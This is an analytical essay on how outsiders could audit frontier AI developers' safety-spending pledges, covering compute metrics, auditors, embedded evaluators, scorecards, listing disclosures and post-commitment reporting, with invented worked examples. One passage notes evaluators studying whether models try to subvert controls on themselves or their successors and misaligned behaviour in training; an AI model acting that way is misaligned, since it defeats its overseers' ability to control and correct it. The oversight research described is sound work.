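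The compute metric divides a company's computing use into pre-training, later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI systems and serving customers. Companies probably track most of this closely to control costs, and Chan and colleagues suggest that an automatic classifier could tag jobs as researchers submit them. But these categories describe stages of work, and safety research can take place in nearly all of them. "Evaluation," for example, includes testing how well a model writes code and testing whether it would help someone build a weapon. Each job therefore needs one tag for its stage and another for its purpose.

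The third metric, called the capital share, is the cost of R&D compute divided by all R&D spending. For the ledger company in year 3, it's 2,000 / 3,000, or 67%. A rising share can mean that AI systems are doing work that people used to do, but it can also reflect larger training runs or a change in chip prices.

Calculating the capital share separately for safety would help to test a common excuse for a fall in safety spending, that automation has made safety research cheaper. If by year 5 the share had risen to 80% in the rest of R&D but stayed at 67% in the safety teams, that would be evidence against the excuse, because automation would seem to have advanced further outside safety.

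Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They name compute distribution and capital share as promising candidates. Industry-wide totals wouldn't show whether a single company had kept its pledge. If four equally large developers each spend 6% on safety, and one drops to 2% while another rises to 10%, the total stays the same. An official or auditor therefore has to see each company's own figures.

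They also concede that outsiders may struggle to verify figures that the companies collect themselves, and suggest that independent third parties check the figures. That leaves open who those third parties should be.

### Accountants and specialist auditors

Accountants already check many figures that aren't part of a company's financial statements. The main international standard for this work, ISAE 3000, allows two levels of confidence. In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state that the figure is fairly presented. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the accountant does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the figure is materially wrong.

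Either way, the standard requires suitable criteria, which roughly means a definition that another competent person could apply with much the same result. "Safety compute" has no such definition yet, so the ledger company would have to write one, with examples of borderline cases, before an accountant could reach any conclusion about its 10%.

*Agreed-upon procedures* avoid part of this difficulty. The company and the accountant agree on a list of tests, and the accountant runs them and reports the results without an overall conclusion. For example, the accountant might report that 60 of 400 draws failed the test for covered work and leave readers to decide how much that matters. This would suit the first year of a pledge, while definitions are still being worked out. But because the company helps choose the tests, it could leave out the 1,000 draws from the rest of R&D, so the company should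 publish the list before the work starts.

Accountants are well qualified to match invoices and payroll, but not to decide whether an experiment was mainly about safety. ISAE 3000 lets them use outside experts for such judgements.

Specialist AI auditors would already have that expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession that uses non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. Its examples of such information include compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews, which cover much of what a spending audit needs. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an auditing institute that launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

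Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, the top two of which they say aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception. Compute may be one of the easier areas in which to rely less on the company's word, since another company issues the invoices.

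They also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on, and to expire when those assumptions stop holding. The end of a spending pledge should be one of the events that make findings expire, because a clean report from year 3 is no evidence about year 4, when the company no longer has to spend the money.

A compliance review is a narrower check. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues at GovAI, 2025) discusses how an outside party could assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Such a review would cover spending only if the developer had written its spending pledge into the framework and kept it there.

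### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

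OpenAI signed up four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training.

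| Evaluator | What it may publish | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | No end date announced |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves | One review, which Anthropic may extend |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Its assessment, without results on internal-only models | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |

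Payment for outside work also varies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, directly for its work, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that the nonprofits would fund themselves. METR's *Featured Research* page says METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

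None of these projects is about safety spending. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers, but no budgets, invoices or payroll. A spending pledge is a safety commitment, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four assessments but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

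Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what a checker needs, because the company plans to let embedded evaluators monitor its published measurements, including the safety share of its R&D compute. But risk assessment staff may have no reason to see cloud bills or rejected budget requests, so METR might need wider access than it has now.

The length of these visits is also a problem, because a team that stays for four months can record a baseline or audit a single year but has to come back to compare spending before and after a commitment lapses. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic likened METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But METR is at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank can't make its regulator's inspectors leave.

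### Secrecy, cost and dependence

Developers worry most that outside checkers will leak their trade secrets. In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. The concern about secrets is real, since an evaluator who learns how one lab trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. Chan and colleagues likewise give compute distribution their highest sensitivity rating because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them.

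Secrecy is a weaker objection to a spending audit than to most other audits. The reviewers can read job descriptions on the company's premises, under a nondisclosure agreement, and the public needs only a few percentages and an error range. Anthropic has already published a safety share for one week, and its prospectus gives enough detail to estimate its research compute. A rival could multiply the two to estimate what Anthropic spends on safety, but that would hardly help the rival build a better model. The audit doesn't need to publish a breakdown of the remaining research, which would reveal much more.

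OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but less so for last year's spending, which the company can no longer change. For spending, a short period to correct factual errors should be enough.

If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every one of the 1,400 draws, at $300 an hour, their 700 hours of work would cost $210,000, or 0.07% of the $300 million they are checking. Reviewing the sample of nearly 10,000 would cost about 0.5%. Matching invoices and interviewing staff would add to this, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since qualified people are much scarcer. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, had three researchers, who spent six days on site.

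A more serious objection is that auditors depend on the developers they audit. An auditor that relies on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, and a nonprofit that takes no fees still needs the developer to give it access.

Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If that becomes a firm pledge, Faculty would be a poor choice to audit it, because its parent, Accenture, would be making half of the pledge. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

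Reviewers who depend on a company for access can still criticize it. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and publicly concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it found that a staff survey cited as evidence had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic still gave METR its deepest level of access some months later. This is one encouraging case, but a company might be less tolerant of a finding that it had broken a promise.

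Employees an auditor needs to interview can also come under pressure. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff at OpenAI must involve the company before they have substantive conversations with anyone it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a safety researcher might now hesitate to tell an auditor that managers had refused her team's requests for compute.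 If the company kept written records of those refusals, the auditor could learn of them without her having to take that risk.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For a spending pledge, the company should appoint the auditor before the commitment begins, for a term that extends beyond its end. Otherwise the company can replace an unwelcome auditor just before the years after the commitment, which are the most important to check.

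### Work that serves two purposes

No independence rule helps when honest experts disagree about what a job was for. Suppose the ledger company's two reviewers gave the same answer for 92% of the draws. That sounds high, but 350 of the 1,400 draws turned out to be covered work, and two people who each picked a quarter of the jobs at random would agree 62.5% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

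(92 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 0.79

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.79 is good. A third reviewer could decide the 112 disputed draws. If kappa were 0.3, the definition would be too vague for anyone to audit, and the company should rewrite it.

Even when reviewers agree about a job, it can be a close call. Suppose that of the 340 draws they confirmed as covered, 80 were jobs that improved the company's products almost as much as they improved safety, and that 50 of the 1,000 draws from the rest of R&D narrowly failed the test. A strict rule would exclude the 80, and a generous rule would include the 50. The table shows the covered share under each rule, with invented results for a second audit in year 5.

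| Rule | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: clear cases only | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Main purpose, as in the pledge | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Generous: includes near misses | 13.9% | 13.5% |

In year 3, the choice of rule changes the estimate by 6.5 percentage points, about ten times the margin of sampling error. An auditor who published only 9.4%, plus or minus 0.66, would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

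The generous figure barely changes while the strict one falls by nearly half, which suggests that the company moved compute from work done purely for safety to projects that also improve its products. If all three figures in the table had fallen by similar proportions, the company would have cut its covered work on any reasonable definition.

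## What outsiders can see without access

Most people who want to know whether a developer kept up its safety spending will never see its job logs or invoices. They have to rely on scorecards, published accounts and indirect signs such as staff departures. A public source is most useful if it measures an amount, would reveal a cut soon after it happened, and is still published after the commitment ends.

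### Scorecards

Wang and colleagues scored companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House commitments. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they searched the company's own documents by hand and with an AI search tool. A company earned a point if the documents showed that it had done what it promised, and no point if the evidence was too thin or the search found none. OpenAI's top score of 83% equals 25 of 30 points, and Apple's 13% equals four.

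Two of the indicators are about safety work. One is whether the company advances AI safety research, and the other is whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. Neither measures how much the company spends.

Suppose the ledger company published 24 safety papers in the last year of its pledge, then halved its safety budget and published 12 the next year. It would earn the research point in both years because it was still advancing safety research. It would lose the point only once it had no safety research that counted, which could take years. The automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a paper from that year could still earn the point at the end of 2024, even if everyone who wrote it had left the company. Losing the point would lower the company's score by only 3.3 percentage points.

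On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, either because their security was poor or because they had published too little about it. A score of zero can't fall, so if one of these companies had dismissed its whole security team the following year, its score would have stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no indicators leave out valuable information, but scorers can apply them more consistently than a sliding scale. The study's choice of evidence is a bigger problem for anyone interested in spending. It used only what companies had deliberately disclosed, and excluded press reports and leaks, so that each company controlled its own score. This ruled out Fortune's reporting on the compute that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received. OpenAI ranked first, even though the study's evidence ran to seven months after the company disbanded that team.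 The White House commitments did not include OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, so the ranking isn't wrong, but it would badly mislead a reader who used it as a guide to safety resources.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out about twice a year, so it is better suited to following a company over time. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

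A company's letter grades can reflect a partial cut in safety spending, but only slightly. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain. If reviewers weighted the four equally and a company fell from an A to an F on that one, its domain score would drop by 1 point and its overall score by a sixth of a point. Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, 2.66, would drop to about 2.49 and keep its C+.

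None of the 37 indicators measures the money, staff or compute a company devotes to safety. The institute chose indicators for which companies publish meaningful evidence. It says it can't assess spending on protecting model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose it.

The institute also sends companies a survey, which includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time xAI had not answered since the index began. The institute publishes the answers in full, and they could be more useful than the grades for checking spending. If a company gave the size of its safety team in two successive editions, anyone could work out the change. But answering is voluntary, and a company whose safety team has shrunk has the most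 reason to stop answering.

The index is fairly useful for identifying what a company lacks. For example, it reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It is also consistent, since 35 of the 37 indicators and nearly all of the reviewers carried over from the previous edition. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so a cut to safety spending later that month would not appear until the next edition.

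### What a stock market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must publish part of its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) became public on 26 October. The company filed an amended version with third-quarter results on 2 November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026).

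Press accounts of the prospectus, including Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the compute bill and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, give no figure for safety research. The prospectus runs to nearly 440 pages and may still contain one, but a large and clearly labelled safety budget would probably have attracted attention.

An outsider can still attempt to estimate what a developer spends on compute for safety work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. That leaves at most $6.57 billion for training, research and internal use, and Tom's Hardware puts the minimum at $5.93 billion. If safety work used 6% of that compute, the share Anthropic reported for one week in July, it cost between $356 million and $394 million over the half-year.

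The range is too narrow because it treats the 6% as exact. If the true average was 4%, the cost could have been as low as $237 million, and if it was 8%, as high as $526 million. The accounts give a good figure for the total but not for safety's share of it. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

Outsiders almost certainly couldn't detect a cut in safety spending from accounts that report only total R&D. Suppose a company spends $6.5 billion on R&D in six months, including $400 million on safety, and then halves the safety spending. If it saves the money, total R&D falls by 3%. Anthropic's R&D spending grew about fivefold in a year, and nobody would notice a 3% difference amid that growth. If the company gives the money to its capability teams instead, the total doesn't change.

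The totals are more useful for putting other claims in proportion. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, cites a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September. If Anthropic's November transfers to safety work, completed and planned, came to 150 people, they involved just under 3% of the staff.

What a company writes about safety in a prospectus is harder to interpret. Companies write these documents to sell shares without inviting lawsuits, so the tone is poor evidence about a safety budget. Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, starting with the risk that the company's models take harmful actions nobody asked for. thezvi argues, perhaps rightly, that the document still plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

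The same is true of statements made around Anthropic's listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised continued investment in safety research, alignment and interpretability. He also said the company's talent would have to go towards checking its systems "even more so than it has already." These statements include only one of the five terms a checkable commitment needs, the activities it covers. They set no amount, so a company could cut safety from 6% of its research to 1% and still be investing in it.

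The main advantage of a stock market listing is that Anthropic has to keep publishing accounts for as long as its shares trade, whatever happens to any pledge. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must also tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has pursued its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A safety-spending figure would fit naturally into that statement.

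Investors can ask for such a figure but would struggle to insist on one because, according to The Tech Portal, the seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors. OpenAI's investors and critics have less information because the company's filing for a listing is confidential, and Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

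Anthropic's compute measurements would fill the gap in its accounts because they include the share of compute used for safety. Soni reports that the company will publish these measurements regularly, though publication is voluntary. If it does, outsiders could combine the safety shares with audited totals over time. No other developer's figures would currently allow this. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring the share, so a rival's percentage might not be comparable with its own.

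### Papers, job advertisements and departures

Outsiders can also watch for signs of what a safety budget pays for. Each can raise a false alarm.

The Future of Life Institute uses published safety research as evidence in its grading. It relies partly on AI Lab Watch, a tracker created by Zach Stein-Perlman. The tracker was last updated in September 2025, so the institute had to add more recent papers itself for its summer 2026 index. Trackers like this often depend on one or two people, so one could easily stop before a three-year pledge ends.

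Papers also describe work from months earlier, so a team that closes in March may still have papers coming out in the autumn. Small counts vary by chance. Suppose the ledger company published 24 safety papers one year and 16 the next. If its underlying rate of publication had not changed and papers appeared at random, a fall at least that large would still happen about 13% of the time. The count could also fall because the company held back papers for security reasons or had its researchers on one long project.

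Job advertisements give earlier notice, since a company that plans to shrink a team usually stops recruiting for it first. Economists routinely use online advertisements to track demand for particular skills. Each month, a checker could record the share of a developer's advertised technical jobs that are in safety. That share would fall if the company cancelled its hiring plans, but also if it had filled every safety job. The measure can miss growth too, because a company can move existing staff without advertising, as Anthropic largely did for its expansion in November.

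When a team closes, outsiders often learn of it within days. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team was a strong public sign that something had gone wrong with the compute pledge. But a closure doesn't show how much safety spending has fallen, because a company that spreads its safety researchers across its product teams might be spending as much on them as before.

Individual departures are much less reliable. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives," as Ghaffary reports. His accusation was about the danger of the whole industry's work and doesn't imply that Anthropic had cut its safety budget. Two months later the company was moving people into safety, so anyone who had taken his resignation as a sign that safety teams were shrinking would have been wrong.

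### Policy pages and people who talk

A company that no longer wants to be held to a pledge may remove or reword the page that contains it. Web archives keep dated copies of many pages, so a reader can compare the wording before and after. GovAI compared versions of Anthropic's policy and showed that the company had dropped its promise to pause.

Archives are patchy, and a company can block automated copying. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents or place them several layers deep in their websites. A checker should therefore save a copy of a pledge on the day it appears, along with any definitions it links to. Nearly a third of the corporate emissions targets for 2020 disappeared without a reported outcome. With a saved copy, someone can at least ask what happened.

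Monitoring developers' public pages for changes can produce false alarms from ordinary maintenance. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy often, so an alert for every change would have gone off repeatedly. Website redesigns can also set off alerts by moving pages.

Of these indirect sources, only staff are likely to know how much a safety team received. Fortune's sources could describe refused requests for compute and compare what the team received with the 20% it had been promised, which no scorecard or set of accounts could have shown.

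But an employee usually sees only one team's budget. In year 3, a researcher on one of the ledger company's uncovered teams could truthfully tell a reporter that her team's funding had been frozen for three years while the company tripled its R&D. That could easily lead to a headline about a safety freeze, even though total safety spending had risen from 10% of R&D to 12%. Reporters can reduce this risk by finding sources on several teams, including some whose funding grew.

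A lack of public complaints from staff doesn't show that a developer has kept up its safety spending. If staff could lose money or be sued for speaking, outsiders may not hear about even a large cut. The Future of Life Institute, for example, criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say against the company.

The table compares the public sources. "Amount" means a quantity of safety spending or a share of it.

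| Source | Does it measure an amount? | How soon would it show a reversal? | Does it continue after a lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' scores | No | Perhaps never, short of a complete stop | No further rounds scheduled |
| Future of Life Institute index | No, apart from any figures in survey answers | At the next edition, if at all | Yes, while the institute runs it |
| Published company accounts | Total R&D only | It would not, without a safety line | Yes, while the shares trade |
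| Anthropic's compute measurements | Yes, as a share | At the next release | Only if Anthropic chooses |
| Safety papers | No | Months to a year or more | Yes, if someone keeps counting |
| Job advertisements | No | Weeks to months | Yes, if someone keeps copies |
| Team closures and departures | No | Days, if they become public | Yes, but irregularly |
| Archived policy pages | No, only the promised amount | Days, for a withdrawn promise | Yes, if someone keeps copies |
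| Staff disclosures | Sometimes | Unpredictable | Yes, if staff are willing to talk |

### A reversal that leaves no signs

Most of the indirect signs change when a company spends fewer dollars, but covered work at the ledger company fell from 10% of R&D to 6% without any cut in dollars. Nobody had to leave the teams doing that work, and no team had to close. The company could have published 24 papers a year throughout and kept the same number of posts open.

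To notice the decline, an outsider has to divide each sign by the size of the company's research. R&D grew from $3 billion in year 3 to $5 billion in year 5, so a steady 24 papers a year falls from 8 per billion dollars to 4.8. That is a 40% drop, the same as the drop in the covered share, though in practice papers won't follow spending so closely. The R&D total in a listed company's accounts is therefore useful, and a private developer that doesn't publish one is harder to study. An outsider might use an estimate of the company's compute instead, but would first have to separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers.

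The calculation for the ledger company also covers only its pledged work. Its other safety teams were growing again by year 5, so an outsider who counted all safety papers would see a smaller decline. Outsiders should count papers in the pledge's categories and count other safety papers separately.

### When weak signs justify an inspection

Several weak signs together can be good evidence. Suppose a checker watches for five signs in the six months after a pledge lapses: safety papers fall by a third, safety job advertisements fall by half, a safety team closes or loses its leader, the pledge disappears from the website, and an employee reports a cut. Assume for now that the signs are independent of one another, that each has a 50% chance of appearing if the company has made a substantial cut and a 20% chance if it has not, and that one company in five makes such a cut. All three numbers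 are invented.

| Inspect after at least | Chance of an inspection if there was a cut | Chance of an inspection if there was no cut | Share of inspections that find a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 97% | 67% | 26% |
| Two signs | 81% | 26% | 44% |
| Three signs | 50% | 6% | 68% |

Waiting for three signs avoids most false alarms but misses half of the real cuts. Acting on one sign would mean inspecting two thirds of the companies that had made no cuts. Inspecting after two signs seems sensible if an inspection costs as little as the sample review in the earlier audit. More than half of these inspections would find no cut, which is acceptable because an inspection with a clean result stays private.

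The table makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because real signs are not independent. If the head of a safety team resigns for family reasons, the company may pause hiring until it finds a successor, and the team may publish less. The checker would then count three signs that share one innocent cause. To correct for this, the checker can ask what single event could explain all the signs, and count those with a shared explanation as one.

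As with baselines, the company and the checker should agree on the list and the trigger before the pledge begins. The agreement should also specify what the inspector may see, because a trigger is useless if the company can then refuse access.

A public accusation needs much stronger evidence than a request to look at the records. On these numbers, a newspaper that reported a safety cut whenever it saw two signs would be wrong more often than right. If it waited for three, it would still be wrong about a third of the time.

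## Reporting and funding that outlast the commitment

The central problem in designing a safety-spending commitment is that a reporting duty written into its terms expires with it, just as inspectors begin to need the reports. This happened with SoftBank's undertakings on Arm. A company that withdraws its commitment early also ends the reports. An inspector called in after two warning signs can then do little, because the company no longer has to open its records.

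The solution is to put the reporting duty, or the money itself, under an arrangement that stays in force after the commitment lapses. These arrangements differ mainly in who can object if the company backs out.

### Tail reporting

*Tail reporting* means continuing to report the same measure for a fixed time after a commitment lapses. The ledger company's pledge ended in year 3. Under a three-year tail, it would publish its covered spending, uncovered spending and total R&D for years 4, 5 and 6, using the year-3 definitions and the same auditor.

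Reporting that stops soon after a commitment ends can miss a slow decline. Canada's drug makers had kept their whole gain two years after their target date, but had lost about half of it after ten. Ten years of reporting is probably too much to ask of an AI developer, whose idea of safety research may be unrecognisable by then. Three years would at least distinguish a company that cut spending once and then held it steady from one whose spending was still falling. A reasonable rule might be to require reporting for as long as the commitment lasted, with a minimum of three years.

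The tail should start when a company withdraws, just as it does when the commitment expires. Otherwise a company that planned to cut its safety teams could withdraw a month early and owe no reports. If the ledger company had withdrawn at the end of year 2, it would still have had to report for years 3, 4 and 5.

Enforcement is the weak point, because the company could break its promise to report for three more years. Paying the auditor in advance helps a little, since the company would then save nothing by cancelling. Three more samples like the one in the ledger audit would cost $630,000, which the company could pay before the pledge begins. It could still refuse to hand over its logs, so the contract should allow the auditor to announce a refusal publicly.

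The reporting tail also ends, so a company that wants to cut safety spending unobserved can wait until year 7. But by then it will have kept up that spending for three years longer than it promised, which is a good return on $630,000 of auditing.

### Notice and reasons

A notice rule requires a company to announce and explain a cut before making it. Similarly, the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. The employer can still close the plant. Workers who receive no notice can sue for up to 60 days' pay and benefits, so the people the law protects can enforce it.

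A cut in safety spending has no such obvious claimant and is harder to define than a factory closure. If the rule counts dollars, the ledger company never has to give notice, because its covered spending stayed at $300 million. If the rule applies when the covered share falls by more than one percentage point in a year, the company can lower the share by 0.9 points a year, from 10% to 6.4% in four years, without giving notice. If the rule instead compared each year's share with the average during the commitment, the company would owe notice in the second year, when the share had fallen by 1.8 points.

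Companies can also give vague reasons for a cut, such as "changing research priorities". A useful notice would state the size of the cut, the teams affected and the risks that would receive less attention. It would also state whether the company had met any conditions it set in advance for making cuts.

Advance notice of a spending cut also gives researchers time to leave before it takes effect. Two or three months' notice would probably give outsiders enough time to react without causing most of the team to leave early.

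### Someone who can sue

A contract can give someone the right to enforce a developer's commitment, which a pledge on a company's website usually doesn't. For example, a developer could agree to supply a university with compute for five years and to report on its safety spending for eight, while the university agrees to use the compute for research and check the reports. If the developer stopped doing either early, the university could go to court.

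The court would ask what the university had lost. That is fairly easy to calculate for missing compute. But if the developer cut its own alignment team, the loss would fall mostly on the public, and the university might win very little. The contract could therefore fix a sum in advance, known as *liquidated damages*, such as $5 million for each missing report. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because American courts generally won't enforce a penalty.

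The university may also prefer not to sue, especially if it hopes for more compute next year. It could accept a weak excuse or quietly agree to amend the contract. Requiring both sides to publish any amendment would make this harder to hide.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over that balance if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a company worth more than a trillion dollars, $2 million is less than 0.0002% of the shares.

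Winning would be much harder, because the law protects informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgement would have approved their decision. Directors who cut safety work from 6% of R&D to 4% would very likely be protected. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that it can't assure them it will achieve its stated purpose (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

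The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they could probably act to protect its safety budget only after a serious breakdown. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says the trustees can't make the directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Setting a safety budget is one of those everyday decisions. The trustees elect three of the seven directors directly and help to nominate a fourth, but appointing or removing the fourth requires the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

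### Money beyond the company's reach

A company could avoid many of these problems by giving the money to independent trustees at the start. Suppose the ledger company wanted to guarantee its additional safety spending of $60 million a year for five years after the lapse. If the trustees earned 4% a year on the money, they would need about $267 million up front.

That $60 million was 2% of the company's R&D in year 3 but would be only 1.2% in year 5. Giving the trustees shares instead of cash might help, because shares tend to gain value as a company grows. But the shares would lose value if the company got into trouble, which may be when it is most tempted to cut safety work.

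Anthropic and OpenAI have both set aside shares for public purposes. These arrangements secure safety spending only if the company cannot take the shares back and the recipients have to spend at least some of the money on safety. Even a permanent safety fund would add little if it paid for work the company would have funded anyway.

#### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Mint's report puts the holding at 846,840,960 shares, worth about $62.7 billion at the $74 listing price it assumes.

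American foundations must distribute at least 5% of their endowment each year, or $3.1 billion for a holding of that size. That is about four times what Anthropic's safety compute would cost in a year, going by its one-week estimate and its accounts for the first half of 2026. But as Boston 25 News explains, the rule doesn't apply to an LLC, which also has to disclose less. The fund could therefore hold its shares for decades without giving anything away.

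None of these press accounts describes the transfer as irrevocable. Anthropic made it "subject to stockholder approval", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. A parent company can normally rewrite the rules of an LLC it wholly owns, or wind it up and take back the assets, unless the LLC's governing agreement prevents this. When Anthropic announced the fund, it said it would give details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

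A tax deduction may be the clearest sign that Anthropic has given shares away for good. Boston 25 News reports that the company can claim one only after it moves donated shares to a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the outlet that the announcement reflects an intention to act in the future more than an action now.

Anthropic's board may, but does not have to, add a further 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The baseline was undisclosed at the time of the announcement, and the formula is ambiguous. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, a tripling of the baseline value would pass two steps and allow the board to add 4%. If each rise is measured from the original baseline, a tripling would pass four steps and allow 8%. Mint refers to successive rises in the share price,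 which supports the first reading, but a company's share price and total value can change by different percentages when it issues new shares.

The uses that these reports mention are donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help with AI's effects on the labour market, but not safety research. Anthropic ruled out lobbying and political giving, but "the public good" is broad enough that the company could choose to include safety research.

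If the fund did support outside safety researchers, it could take over grants that Anthropic would have made itself. Group-wide accounts should include a wholly owned fund, but a checker would still need them to list the fund's safety grants separately.

Anthropic also says that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, counting its co-founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations. The fund accounts for about a quarter of that. According to Mint, the co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are non-binding.

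#### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has the opposite structure, because its nonprofit controls the company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26%. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

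These assets are much harder for the company to recover than those in Anthropic's fund. A charity has to use its property for charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can go to court if it doesn't. But charity law doesn't require the foundation to keep funding any particular programme, so its spending promises are less secure than its assets.

In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience without giving a time frame. In March 2026, it pledged to grant $1 billion "over the next year", according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Observer describes the pledge as at least $1 billion "this year". The deadline could therefore be December 2026 or March 2027.

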